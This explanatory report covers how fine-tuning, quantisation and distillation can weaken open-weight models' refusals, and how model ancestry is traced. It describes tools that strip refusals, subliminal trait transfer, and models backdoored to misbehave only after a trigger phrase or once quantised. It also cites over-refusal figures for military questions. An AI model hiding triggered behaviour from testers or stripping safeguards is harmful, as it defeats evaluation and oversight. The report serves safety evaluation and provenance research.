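Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning can weaken a chat model's refusals even when the training data is harmless. The size of the effect varies. In later experiments by Guo and colleagues, models that had given harmful answers to almost no test requests did so for up to 85.7% of them after training on 100 harmless examples. Their accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%, so a developer who tested only accuracy would see a slight decline and miss the weakened refusals.

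Cao and colleagues found that the effect of fine-tuning on safeguards depends on the type of training data. With LoRA, training on general instructions or programming tasks raised compliance with harmful requests by at least 10 percentage points in 54 of 63 runs, compared with 3 of 42 runs for mathematics or medical questions. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 0.7% of harmful requests before training on instructions or code, 34% to 59% after LoRA training, and 54% to 84% after full fine-tuning. Runs that differed only in their random starting point ended up as much as 26 percentage points apart.

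Fine-tuning on mathematics isn't always safe, however. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on a standard set of school problems substantially weakened refusals in Llama 3.1 8B, whereas Cao and colleagues trained the same model on the same set and saw no such effect. Differences in training presumably explain this, so a business can't assume that its own fine-tune is safe because someone else's was. *RefusalGuard* also presents a method that preserves refusals much better while still teaching the mathematics. Such methods help people who fine-tune in good faith, but they can't stop someone from deliberately removing refusals.

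### Quantisation

Simple quantisation can change refusals only through rounding errors. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested 51 combinations of six small models and various number formats. In nine of them, refusal rates fell by 12 to 68 points while the quality of ordinary answers held steady or improved. The largest fall was in a GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B, which refused harmful requests at a rate 68 points lower than the original model but scored 8 points higher on one quality measure.

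Seven of the nine came from the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions. The k-quants that most home users download did better. Q4_K_M changed refusal rates by less than 3 percentage points in every model, though Q2_K changed them by up to 16.

Compression can also make a model more cautious. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, gave three small models 400 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a request to get around refusals. Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45.0% of them at full precision and 34.8% when compressed to four bits, but the four-bit version also refused more harmless requests written in the same style. Qwen2.5 3B showed no clear change on these prompts, but its rate of harmful answers rose from 18.0% to 24.2% in a second test designed to push models towards complying. Qwen3 4B didn't change significantly in either test.

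Kaya then replaced the real rounding errors with random ones of the same size, and the average effect was close to zero. When Kaya scaled the real errors up or down, behaviour changed roughly in proportion. The effect therefore depends on the particular pattern of errors, which differs between quantisation methods even at the same number of bits. Neither model's shift appeared in Kaya's Q4_K_M files. This may be why results for the same model conflict. Llama 3.2 3B's refusal rate fell 23 points under AWQ in Kadadekar's tests, but the model became more cautious under a simpler four-bit method in Kaya's.

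Compressing a model's key-value cache can also make it refuse fewer harmful requests. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) measured refusals on 320 such requests. Llama 3.1 8B refused 65.3% of them before compression, 65.0% with a four-bit cache and 34.7% with a two-bit cache. Gemma 2 9B's refusal rate fell from 72.8% to 13.4% at two bits. The overall rate can change little even when a model starts refusing different requests. Mistral 7B's rate fell by only about two points at four bits, but the model answered a fifth of the requests it had refused before compression and refused others it had answered.

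### What a student takes from its teacher

Training a finished chat model on a teacher model's text can weaken its refusals, just as other fine-tuning does. Cao and colleagues tested several datasets, including Stanford's Alpaca, which an OpenAI model wrote. Training on Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 LoRA runs on seven chat models, by a median of 22 points. A student model can't learn the teacher's refusals from its answers to harmless questions, so a developer who wants the student to refuse has to include harmful requests, with the teacher's refusals, among the examples.

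A teacher model can also pass on traits that its examples never mention. Cloud and colleagues described this in July 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experimental design. Researchers instruct a teacher to love cats, for example, and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers and separators, then fine-tune a student model on about 10,000 of the remaining examples. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than it did before fine-tuning.

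In one of the original experiments, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano went from naming owls in 12% of its answers to naming them in more than 60%. Cloud and colleagues also found that a teacher model trained to behave badly could pass on that behaviour through numbers it generated.

The effect generally requires the teacher and student to share a base model. When both start from the same weights, a small training step that brings the student's numbers closer to the teacher's also tends to bring its other behaviour closer. There is no reason to expect this when the starting weights differ, and Cloud and colleagues generally didn't see it. The effect therefore shouldn't arise when DeepSeek's R1 teaches Qwen and Llama models. The risk is greater when a developer uses one fine-tune of a model to write training data for another, and inspecting the data wouldn't reveal the problem.

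Nief and colleagues found the effect much less robust than it first seemed. It grew and then shrank as they raised the LoRA rank, disappeared with full fine-tuning, and never appeared in Llama 3.1. It also depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation. One Qwen student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% without a system prompt, compared with 9% before training. It is unclear whether these results apply to OpenAI's models, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how it fine-tunes them. Nief and colleagues tested only harmless preferences, such as favourite animals, trees and bands.

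### Hidden behaviour and what a downloader can check

The wolf example shows how an altered model can pass a test and behave differently in use, since anyone who tested it without the system prompt would have noticed very little. Someone could deliberately train a model to behave harmfully only after a particular phrase. Quantisation can also be the trigger. Kaya cites Egashira and colleagues, who built models that behave well at full precision but misbehave once quantised. A careful user could test such a model, find nothing wrong, compress it and end up with a harmful one.

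Some checks on a downloaded model are easy. A checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, shows whether the download matches the file the publisher uploaded, but not how the publisher made it. Comparing the downloaded model's weights with those of its supposed base model can support or undermine the claim that one was derived from the other. A user who doesn't trust a stranger's compressed file can also download the developer's original and quantise it themselves, which avoids relying on the stranger but gives no protection if the original is rigged.

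To learn how a file behaves, the user has to test it alongside the original on the same prompts, and a handful of prompts isn't enough. Even at eight bits, where overall rates hardly moved, Kaya found that the verdict changed on 3% to 10% of prompts. The thing to count is how many prompts changed in each direction. In the jailbreak test, the original Llama complied with 54 prompts that the four-bit version didn't, and the four-bit version complied with 13 that the original didn't:

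$$\frac{54-13}{400} \approx 10.3\ \text{percentage points.}$$

If compression had no effect, the 67 changed verdicts should split roughly evenly, and a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a million tests.

Measuring a model's internals has so far been less useful than testing its behaviour. Kadadekar tried four internal measurements, and none reliably identified the compressed versions that had lost their refusals. A simpler screen based on how the models worded their refusals flagged all ten of the worst cases and rated 23 of the 45 compressed versions as low risk. But Kadadekar calibrated the screen on those same versions, so it may do worse on others. Behavioural tests also can't rule out a trigger that the tester never tries.

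### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Since anyone can remove a model's refusals, testing only the released version is a poor guide to what others could do with it. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers therefore tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They first trained the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, to stop refusing, which cut refusal rates to nearly zero with no loss of general ability. They then trained it further in biology and hacking.

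The biology version beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one internal test and did worse on the others. On outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1. The hacking version hardly improved, and without hints it solved none of the exercises on simulated networks. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level of risk, which in biology means giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's safety advisers reviewed the tests and concluded the retrained model didn't reach that level either.

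This is much better evidence than a refusal rate, but it supports only a narrow conclusion. OpenAI argued in part that gpt-oss added little to what existing open models could do. Wallace and colleagues themselves point out that this standard could allow a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, to eventually reach a dangerous level. The result also depends on how capable gpt-oss was. Open models have since become much stronger, so each needs its own test.

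### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

One safeguard that doesn't depend on refusals is to keep the model from learning dangerous material. OpenAI tried a mild version with gpt-oss, filtering out hazardous text and roughly halving several biology data sets. This seems to have made little difference. gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without the same reduction.

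For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered data. For the strictest version, they discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, which removed about 8% of the main collection. The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered model on tests of knowledge about such threats, but just as well on unrelated tests.

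O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on relevant text. The models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens, whereas earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Harmless fine-tuning didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a competing method that disrupts how an already trained model processes harmful text.

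Even so, further training can restore capabilities. The 300 million tokens amount to about 0.05% of the models' original training data, and a well-funded group could use far more. Wallace and colleagues concede that training gpt-oss on the documents OpenAI had filtered out might make it more dangerous than their tests did.

Retraining may not be necessary, because the filtered models answered questions well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood retraining combined with supplied documents. As they point out, someone who can find those documents could also read them without the model. Filtering therefore protects best where the information is hard to find. The evidence also comes from small models and multiple-choice questions about facts, and facts are easier to filter out than a skill.

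Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is a harder case for filtering because hacking is largely a skill and overlaps with ordinary programming. According to TechInformed, British and American government testers had found that the refusals of its predecessor, Kimi K3, did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. K3 was not especially good at them. On ExploitBench, which NIST, the American standards agency, describes as 41 tasks in developing ways to exploit software flaws, K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, while the strongest models in the comparison did so on about 20 tasks.

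Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, which is K3 with further training, in October 2026. Constantin reported that removing cyberattack material from that training cut the model's score on one hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. K3 had scored 33%, so the filter removed about a sixth of the 57.5-point gain. Much of the rest probably came from better programming and longer independent work, which Moonshot wanted to improve. Filtering the further training also can't remove what K3 had already learned.

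The UK's AI Security Institute reported on 8 December that K3.1 Pro does about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on simulated networks. This comes from *The most significant finding* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a commentary that ChatGPT wrote from the institute's research. If the commentary is accurate, the filtered model is still very capable at hacking. Someone with the weights could try to regain the missing 9.5 points by training on the material that Moonshot left out. The main obstacle is the cost of retraining a model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

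### Refusals in military use

A soldier who asks how insurgents hide roadside bombs, in order to find them, may use the same words as an insurgent. EdgeRunner AI, an American company that makes military models, measured how often models refuse such questions. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 public models and three of the company's own on 221 questions that US Army veterans wrote without AI help. The table shows a selection. Where the two figures total less than 100%, the remainder covers cases in which the model evaded the question, returned nothing or lacked the information.

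| Model | Refused | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 98.2% | 1.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 97.0% | 3.0% |
| EdgeRunner 20B | 96.7% | 3.0% |
| GPT 5.2 | 95.2% | 4.2% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 64.6% | 28.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 45.1% | 39.2% |
| EdgeRunner Medium | 33.8% | 63.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 25.8% | 66.7% |

EdgeRunner 20B, a version of gpt-oss-20b fine-tuned for military work, refused requests at almost the same rate as the original. Fine-tuning can weaken refusals by accident, but it doesn't always, even when the developer wants fewer refusals.

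The veterans chose questions they expected models to refuse, so these rates don't describe military questions in general. EdgeRunner also has a commercial interest in showing that civilian models are unsuitable. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a set of questions based on military doctrine, reports refusal rates of at most 1.7%. DeepSeek R1 refused 1.3% of those questions, compared with 25.8% of the veterans'. But the few refusals in *ARMOR 2025* tended to concern serious matters, such as when troops may open fire or how they should treat detainees, where a soldier may urgently need the right answer.

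Removing refusals can also make a model worse at other tasks. When FitzGerald and colleagues altered EdgeRunner 20B until it answered about 70% of the veterans' questions, its scores on other military tasks fell by 2% on average. When it answered 93%, they fell by 14%. EdgeRunner therefore favours training military models without such refusals from the start, though FitzGerald and colleagues would remove only those that interfere with a mission.

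Removing refusals also removes a check on misuse. On an air-gapped laptop, no outside provider sees the questions, so a refusal may be the only thing stopping a thief, a disloyal soldier or someone planning to mistreat a prisoner. The check is crude, since a model that refuses 97% of legitimate questions is not separating lawful requests from unlawful ones. Passwords, logs and supervision could prevent some misuse without blocking legitimate users. But a military buyer would also need to know how often a model refuses unlawful requests. EdgeRunner's test can't measure that because all of its questions are legitimate, so a model that answered everything would get a perfect score.

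## How derivatives multiply and how their ancestry is traced

Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B in August 2026. By 22 August the model hub Hugging Face listed a file named Qwen3.8-27B-heretic-ara-MXFP6-MXFP8-DFlash2-GGUF, which nobody had yet downloaded. The name lists the original model and then the changes made to it, in order. One account had put Alibaba's weights through Heretic, a program that edits a model so that it stops refusing requests. A second account had stored the result in six and eight bits per weight, set it up for speculative decoding and packed it into a GGUF file. The file's entry gives the uncensored copy as its base model, not Alibaba's original.

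### From official weights to copies of copies

A release begins with the developer's own files, which often include a quantised copy of the model. Qwen's *Collections* page on the hub, for example, lists an eight-bit version of Qwen4-35B-A3B from Alibaba's account. Some developers also make GGUF files. Tencent published GGUF files for its Hy3 model within eleven days of releasing it, according to *Four weeks of open weights* (2026), a survey of that summer's releases.

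The first derivatives of an open model usually come from someone other than its developer. Converting a model takes little computing, so GGUF files can appear within hours of its release if llama.cpp already supports the architecture. Fine-tunes take longer because they need data and time on a graphics card, and merges need existing fine-tunes to combine. Several people can then quantise and convert each fine-tune or merge, at several precisions.

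Converted copies can get more downloads than the original. *Four weeks of open weights* gives 1.14 million downloads for Ornith-1.0-35B, a programming model, and 1.79 million for its GGUF version. The GGUF version of Qwythos-9B, the doubtful Claude distillation, had 2.04 million.

Delangue (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, put the number of public GGUF models at 176,000 in May. About 5,100 new ones appeared each month between October and February, and about 9,200 a month in March and April. Merging seems to have declined. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), a study of the hub's download history, found that merged models' share of downloads among popular models fell from 3.8% in 2023 to 1.3% in 2025, while quantised models' share rose from 1.1% to 12.2%.

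### The intermediaries

A few groups that train no large models now repackage developers' models for users. The account lmstudio-community supplies files for LM Studio, a desktop program that runs models locally. mlx-community converts models for Apple's MLX software, and Comfy packages image generators. In the year to August 2025, these three accounted for over 22% of downloads of models less than a year old, according to Longpre and colleagues. lmstudio-community alone had 16.4%, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek and 4.6% for Qwen.

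Besides converting models, Unsloth chooses a precision for each layer, corrects mistakes in developers' templates for formatting conversations, and publishes four-bit copies for people who want to fine-tune with its free training software. Someone who fine-tunes one of these copies may well name Unsloth's version as the parent. Constellation Research, which quotes Hugging Face's summer 2026 report at length, lists Unsloth as the third-largest source of derivatives on the hub, after Qwen and Google.

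Intermediaries' errors spread to everyone downstream, and the developer's tests don't cover the files that intermediaries publish. A user who downloads a four-bit copy relies on a volunteer's choice of quantisation method, and Kadadekar's experiments showed that this choice can determine whether the model refuses harmful requests.

### Three counts of the same hub

Hugging Face counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives in its summer report, 2.6 times as many as for all of Meta's models. Google's models had 82,506. Qwen had gained 180 to 210 a day since January. Alibaba made very few of these derivatives itself. Qwen's own account published 54 of the 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). The number of Qwen derivatives had passed 170,000 by the end of November, according to *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. That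 is about what the earlier daily rate would give.

Most American open models above 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were fine-tuned, quantised, converted or hardware-adapted versions of Chinese models, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, an account of the summer report by the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻. The chip makers AMD and NVIDIA each published more than 200 models that year, many of them tuned to demonstrate the companies' own hardware.

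Two independent studies used different rules, so their figures aren't interchangeable with Hugging Face's.

| Study | Models covered | Treatment of derivatives | Finding on size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, summer 2026 | 2.96 million public repositories | Includes conversions | 83% of all-time downloads go to models under 1 billion parameters |
| Lambert and Brand, to March 2026 | About 1,500 language models | Leaves out GGUF and MLX copies and anything with five downloads or fewer | About 75% go to models under 10 billion |
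| Longpre and colleagues, to August 2025 | 851,000 models of all kinds | Traces popular models back to their parents by hand | Median downloaded model in 2025 has 406 million |

Qwen's lead is even larger under the stricter rules. Lambert and Brand found that Qwen's share of new fine-tunes and adapters rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%.

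Few people chat with models under 1 billion parameters, despite the 83% figure. That figure covers only models whose size is known, and it includes many that don't write text. One of them, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, turns sentences into lists of numbers for search engines, and programs downloaded it 1.55 billion times in seven months. Lambert and Brand exclude such models, which largely explains why the downloads they count are spread over bigger ones.

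All three sources show that downloads are extremely concentrated. In Hugging Face's data, 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of downloads, and 85.6% have fewer than 200 downloads each. Longpre and colleagues found that 2,875 models accounted for 49.6% of downloads over five years. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* attributes nearly half of downloads to only about 200 models. Both figures could be right, because Longpre and colleagues pooled the top 200 models from each of 265 weeks, and the list changed as old models fell out of use.

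### What the counts miss

A download counter records requests for a file, many of which come from machines. For example, the automated tests of vLLM, a program for running models on servers, repeatedly fetch an old 125-million-parameter model that hardly anyone uses. Longpre and colleagues reduce this problem by counting at most one download per user, model and day. They count 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models over five years. Under Hugging Face's looser public count, Qwen alone reached about 2.045 billion in the first seven months of 2026, according to eWeek's *Alibaba’s Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google* (2026). Use has grown a lot since 2025, but probably not enough to explain how Qwen nearly matched the five-year total in seven months.

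Empty repositories and spam can inflate counts of derivatives. Creating a repository takes one command, and a training script may create one before training begins and leave it empty if the run fails. Lambert and Brand attribute a jump in June 2024 mostly to spam that survived their filter. AI agents now add to the total too. Software that identified itself as an agent created about one in seven new repositories in September 2026, according to 凤凰网.

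Much use of open models goes almost unrecorded. A company may download a model once and run it on a thousand servers, and an army may carry one copy onto a closed network and install it on every laptop there. Hugging Face also can't track copies on other sites, such as Alibaba's hub, ModelScope. The number of derivatives is therefore a poor measure of how many people use a model, though it is a fair measure of how many experiment with it in public.

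### Why Alibaba counts 300,000

Alibaba claims more than 300,000 Qwen derivatives, a figure that Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, attributes to an emailed statement. The figure came out the day after Hugging Face's report and is almost twice Hugging Face's count. The one-day difference can't explain the gap, because at 200 new derivatives a day Hugging Face's count would take two years to reach 300,000.

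Alibaba's figure probably covers more platforms. eWeek says the company's download total spans several, and its derivative count likely does too, so a model posted on both Hugging Face and ModelScope may count twice. Alibaba may also include more distant descendants. Hugging Face lists Unsloth as a source in its own right, so some models trained on Unsloth's copies of Qwen may count towards Unsloth instead of Qwen. Without Alibaba's definition, readers can't tell how much each of these factors contributes. The company's download figure is also ambiguous, because Rai describes the 3 billion downloads as six months' worth, while eWeek calls them cumulative.

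### The declared parent

Most of these counts rely on a base-model tag that the uploader types. Every repository has a model card, and its header can contain this tag, which gives the parent model's name. The hub also records the derivative's relationship to its parent, such as adapter, fine-tune, quantised copy or merge. A program can build a family tree by following the tags from one repository to the next.

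In the August example, the tag leads from the GGUF file to the uncensored copy, and that copy's tag should lead to Alibaba. If one uploader leaves the tag out, neither that upload nor anything derived from it can be traced to the original through tags. An uncensored copy of Qwen3.6-27B, which a user made in April with the same program, has the original's name in its title but no base-model tag. Uploaders sometimes leave out the licence terms too.

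The hub doesn't check a model's tags against its weights. Longpre and colleagues had trained annotators document the 2,875 most popular models in their study because the automatic records were often incomplete. When a model had several parents, they credited only the first, so a merge of two families counts towards only one of them. False tags are easiest to spot on adapters, because an adapter works properly only with the base model it was trained on.

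### Comparing weights

Anyone who has both files can test a claimed relationship. The simplest method takes a row of weights $a$ from one model and the matching row $b$ from the other, and computes their cosine similarity,

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}} .$$

Identical rows score 1. Two unrelated rows of 4,096 random numbers typically score within about 0.016 of zero, because the products of their paired numbers are as often negative as positive and mostly cancel out.

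Quantised weights still closely resemble the originals. In the earlier rounding example, the cosine similarity between the four weights and their restored four-bit values is 0.9985. If a model's weights follow a bell curve, keeping only the sign of each weight still gives a similarity of about 0.80 to the original. Retraining lowers the similarity, but not by much if few of the stored integers change, as in Sukthanker and Cameron's two-bit training.

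Fine-tuning doesn't hide a model's ancestry either. If training moved every weight by a random amount half as large as the weight's typical size, the similarity between the original and fine-tuned weights would still be about 0.89, and ordinary fine-tuning moves weights far less.

These examples are clear-cut, but a similarity of 0.05 is ambiguous. It could be left over from a common ancestor after very long training, or it could be a trait common to all models of the same design. An investigator needs to know how often unrelated models would score that high.

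### A test with a known error rate

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to calculate this without a collection of unrelated models. Each layer of a network contains thousands of internal units, each with its own row of weights. Before training, all the weights are random, so the order of the units is arbitrary. If someone reorders the units and rearranges the next table of weights to match, the model's outputs stay the same.

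If two models started from separate random weights, unit 500 in one has no special relation to unit 500 in the other, so shuffling one model's units should not make the two models look less alike. If one model descends from the other, unit 500 in one matches unit 500 in the other, and shuffling destroys the match.

In its basic form, the test measures the similarity of the two models, shuffles the units of one of them $T$ times and measures again each time. If $k$ of the shuffled versions score at least as high as the original order, then

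$$p=\frac{1+k}{1+T} .$$

If none of 999 shuffles scores as high, $p$ is 0.001. An investigator who treats only such results as evidence of a relationship will wrongly link at most one in a thousand unrelated pairs, whatever text the models were trained on. This guarantee requires that the starting weights are independent and that training treats all units alike.

The formula doesn't limit the opposite error of missing a real relationship. Zhu and colleagues measured this error on all 210 pairs of 21 open models, and their tests identified every related pair, including some in which one model had undergone extensive further training.

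A thief can defeat the basic test by shuffling the units of a stolen model before publishing it. To handle this, Zhu and colleagues use the two separate tables that, in most current models, feed each unit in the large blocks between attention steps. They pair one model's units with the other's using the first table, then again using the second. If the models are related, the two pairings agree, whatever order the units are in. This version has no exact error guarantee, though it behaved as if it did in their experiments. It also works between models of different sizes, and the researchers used it to identify which parts of Llama 3.1 8B were kept when Meta pruned it to make Llama 3.2 3B.

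Neither version of the independence test shows which model was derived from the other. Two fine-tunes of the same Llama model will fail the test even though neither came from the other. Establishing the direction of descent requires release dates and training records.

### When only the outputs are available

If a company builds on an open model and offers the result only through an API, an investigator has to compare the models' answers. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, give the suspected derivative and its possible parent the same prompts and count how often they choose the same next token. All competent models agree quite often, so they also compare the suspected derivative with a set of unrelated models. They infer a relationship only if it agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with any of the unrelated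 models.

On two collections with more than 600 models in total, 90–95% of the relationships this test reported were real, and it found 80–90% of those that existed. These are good results for a test that doesn't need access to the models' weights. But the models were small, with at most 4 billion parameters, and a larger share of the reported relationships would be false in a search through thousands of mostly unrelated models.

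A developer who expects copying can train a model to give an odd answer to a secret prompt, so that copies can be identified later. Such a fingerprint can survive ordinary fine-tuning, but it cannot help trace models already released without one. Asking a model its name is much less reliable. DeepSeek's V3 sometimes gave its name as ChatGPT, which could result from distillation or from the many ChatGPT conversations on the public web.

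### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

The best-known dispute over ancestry involved a test with no known error rate. On 30 June 2025, Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion parameters, and said it had trained the model on its own Ascend chips. Within days, an anonymous group called HonestAGI posted an analysis on GitHub claiming that Huawei had started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei could have done so by copying the smaller model's weights into several experts and training further, a technique called upcycling.

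HonestAGI measured how widely the weights vary in each layer's attention tables. For each type of table, this gives one number per layer, which together form a curve from the first layer to the last. The correlation between Pangu's and Qwen's curves was 0.927, where 1 would mean curves of identical shape. The group also pointed to similarities in other parts of the attention layers, and readers noticed that some of Huawei's published code carried a Qwen copyright notice.

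Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on 5 July. It said that it had not made Pangu by further training another company's model, that the architecture was new, and that the team had used some open-source code and kept the notices its licences required. This is a reasonable explanation for the copyright notice, because developers often reuse the code that defines a network without using anyone's weights.

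A reply on HonestAGI's page, posted in the name of the Pangu team, criticised the method. Using the same calculation, it reported that Baichuan2-13B, a model from another Chinese company, had correlations of 0.86 with Qwen2.5-14B and 0.84 with Pangu. If these figures are right, high correlations are normal even for models that nobody accuses of copying. Pangu's 0.927 correlation with Qwen2.5-14B is higher still, but the accusers could not say how rarely a model that wasn't copied would score that high.

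The method's weakness is that it reduces tables with millions of weights to a few dozen numbers. Neighbouring layers tend to have similar values, so two smooth curves can match by accident, and this is especially likely when the models have the same number of layers and similar training settings. Both sets of weights were public, so a unit-by-unit comparison like that of Zhu and colleagues would have been much stronger evidence either way, although very long training could have made the traces faint.

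Then an anonymous writer who claimed to work on Pangu alleged that a group inside Huawei had repeatedly passed off other companies' models as its own. The account was detailed, but nobody outside the company could confirm it. Reuters could not find out who was behind HonestAGI either.

The correlation justified a closer look at Pangu but didn't prove copying. Huawei's denial didn't settle the question either, because it didn't include training logs or early checkpoints (copies of the model saved near the start of training), which could have shown whether the weights began as random numbers. Alibaba's licence allowed others to build on Qwen2.5-14B, so the main remaining question was whether Huawei had told the truth about how it made Pangu.

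### Students and secret models

Most distilled students share no weights with their teachers, so weight tests can't identify the teacher even when the student's maker hasn't tried to hide it. A weight test of Qwythos-9B should point to Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B and reveal nothing about Claude.

Comparing outputs is more promising but harder to interpret. A student may resemble its teacher in wording and habits, but so may any model trained on enough of the teacher's published answers. The student may also have had several teachers, or its maker may have rewritten the answers before training. A secret prompt planted in the teacher helps trace the student only if the student's training data includes that prompt and its answer. This is why Anthropic's case against the Chinese laboratories relies on account records and traffic patterns rather than tests of their models.

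An investigator has neither the weights of a classified model nor an API to query. The hub's counter may include a single download made when someone copied the base model onto a closed network, indistinguishable from millions of others. Outsiders have to rely on contract notices, technical papers and the makers' own disclosures. If these sources name a base model, outsiders can verify it no more easily than they can verify an uploader's tag.

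## Military derivatives in the United States and allied countries

EdgeRunner 20B is one of the few military derivatives with a public account of its base model, training and test results. EdgeRunner AI, a company founded by American veterans, made it from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025) describe the work in *EdgeRunner 20B* and claim that the model, which runs on a laptop, performs as well on military questions as GPT-5, OpenAI's leading closed model when they tested it.

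### How EdgeRunner 20B was made

The training data came from military documents and websites. A program split each document into passages, and a language model summarised the whole document. Another model used the summary and one passage at a time to write several questions and answers about the passage. The summary supplied context that a single passage lacks, such as which operation or vehicle it concerns, and FitzGerald and colleagues found that it made the questions more relevant and the answers more accurate. A third model graded each pair as pass, fix or fail. It rewrote pairs with small faults, such as bad formatting, and discarded the failures, which left 1.6 million records.

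FitzGerald and colleagues converted gpt-oss-20b's four-bit MXFP4 weights to 16 bits, trained the whole model, and rounded the result back to MXFP4 with an NVIDIA tool. Training usually takes 16 bytes of memory per weight, or about 335 GB for this model's roughly 21 billion weights, so the company needed a cluster of data-centre cards even though the finished model fits on a laptop.

They made more than 40 full fine-tuning runs to find good settings. The final version used a learning rate of 0.000001, batches of about 6.3 million tokens and ten passes through the data. That rate is a thirtieth of the one O'Neill and colleagues found best for full fine-tuning. Higher rates did a lot of damage. In three otherwise identical runs, raising the learning rate tenfold multiplied errors on infantry questions by 4.6 and doubled those on general military questions. Small batches also disturbed the model's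 reasoning.

One surprising finding is that the model did slightly better when its training examples used Alpaca's conversation format instead of the format it has in use. FitzGerald and colleagues think training in Alpaca's format did less harm to the model's reasoning habits. Their published figures support the claim only weakly. A similar run in the normal format made 3% more errors on the largest test but 25% fewer on the medical one.

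Adding reasoning traces made the results worse. The larger gpt-oss-120b wrote traces for the entire training set, and FitzGerald and colleagues report a decline in every case compared with otherwise identical runs. In the pair of runs in their table, traces did worse in nine of twelve comparisons and better in three, but on the 5,000-question test they did worse at every setting. The proposed explanation is that the training was meant to add knowledge, and simple question-and-answer pairs do that best. The very low learning rate seems to have preserved the model's reasoning well enough without traces.

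### The comparison with GPT-5

The four military tests consist of questions with written answers. AI helped write the questions on infantry work (combat arms), battlefield medicine and general military knowledge, and three Army officers checked them. A former Army cyber expert wrote the cyber questions without AI. Both models took each test at low, medium and high reasoning effort, which makes 12 comparisons. The table gives the difference in errors at the same setting, calculated from the published figures, and FitzGerald and colleagues' verdict at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. A minus sign means that EdgeRunner 20B made fewer errors than GPT-5.

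| Test | Questions | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combat arms | 180 | −5%, tie | −27%, tie | −35%, win |
| Combat medic | 446 | −8%, tie | +32%, tie | +69%, loss |
| Cyber | 142 | +24%, tie | +39%, tie | −9%, tie |
| General military | 5,000 | +5%, loss | −5%, win | −5%, win |

Three wins, two losses and seven ties is a good result for a model this small, but it is not parity. A tie here means only that the test could not tell the two models apart. Take the cyber questions at medium effort, where EdgeRunner 20B made 39% more errors. The published p-value of 0.42 implies a standard error of about 49 percentage points, so the 95% interval for the true difference is

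$$39 \pm 1.96 \times 49 \approx -56\%\ \text{to}\ +135\%.$$

EdgeRunner 20B's true error rate might be less than half of GPT-5's or more than double it. To show that two models perform equally well, a researcher has to decide beforehand the largest difference that would not matter, then test the models on enough questions to rule out anything larger.

FitzGerald and colleagues publish only relative errors, so a reader can't see how often either model was wrong. The standard errors do set a limit, however. If $r$ is the standard error as a fraction of the error rate $e$, and $n$ is the number of questions, then

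$$e \le \frac{1}{1 + r^2 n},$$

because marks between 0 and 1 can't vary more than marks that are always one or the other. For GPT-5 on the cyber test, $r$ is 0.41 and $n$ is 142, so its error rate was at most about 4%, or six questions. The 39% difference therefore comes to about two answers. A test this easy will produce ties between most good models.

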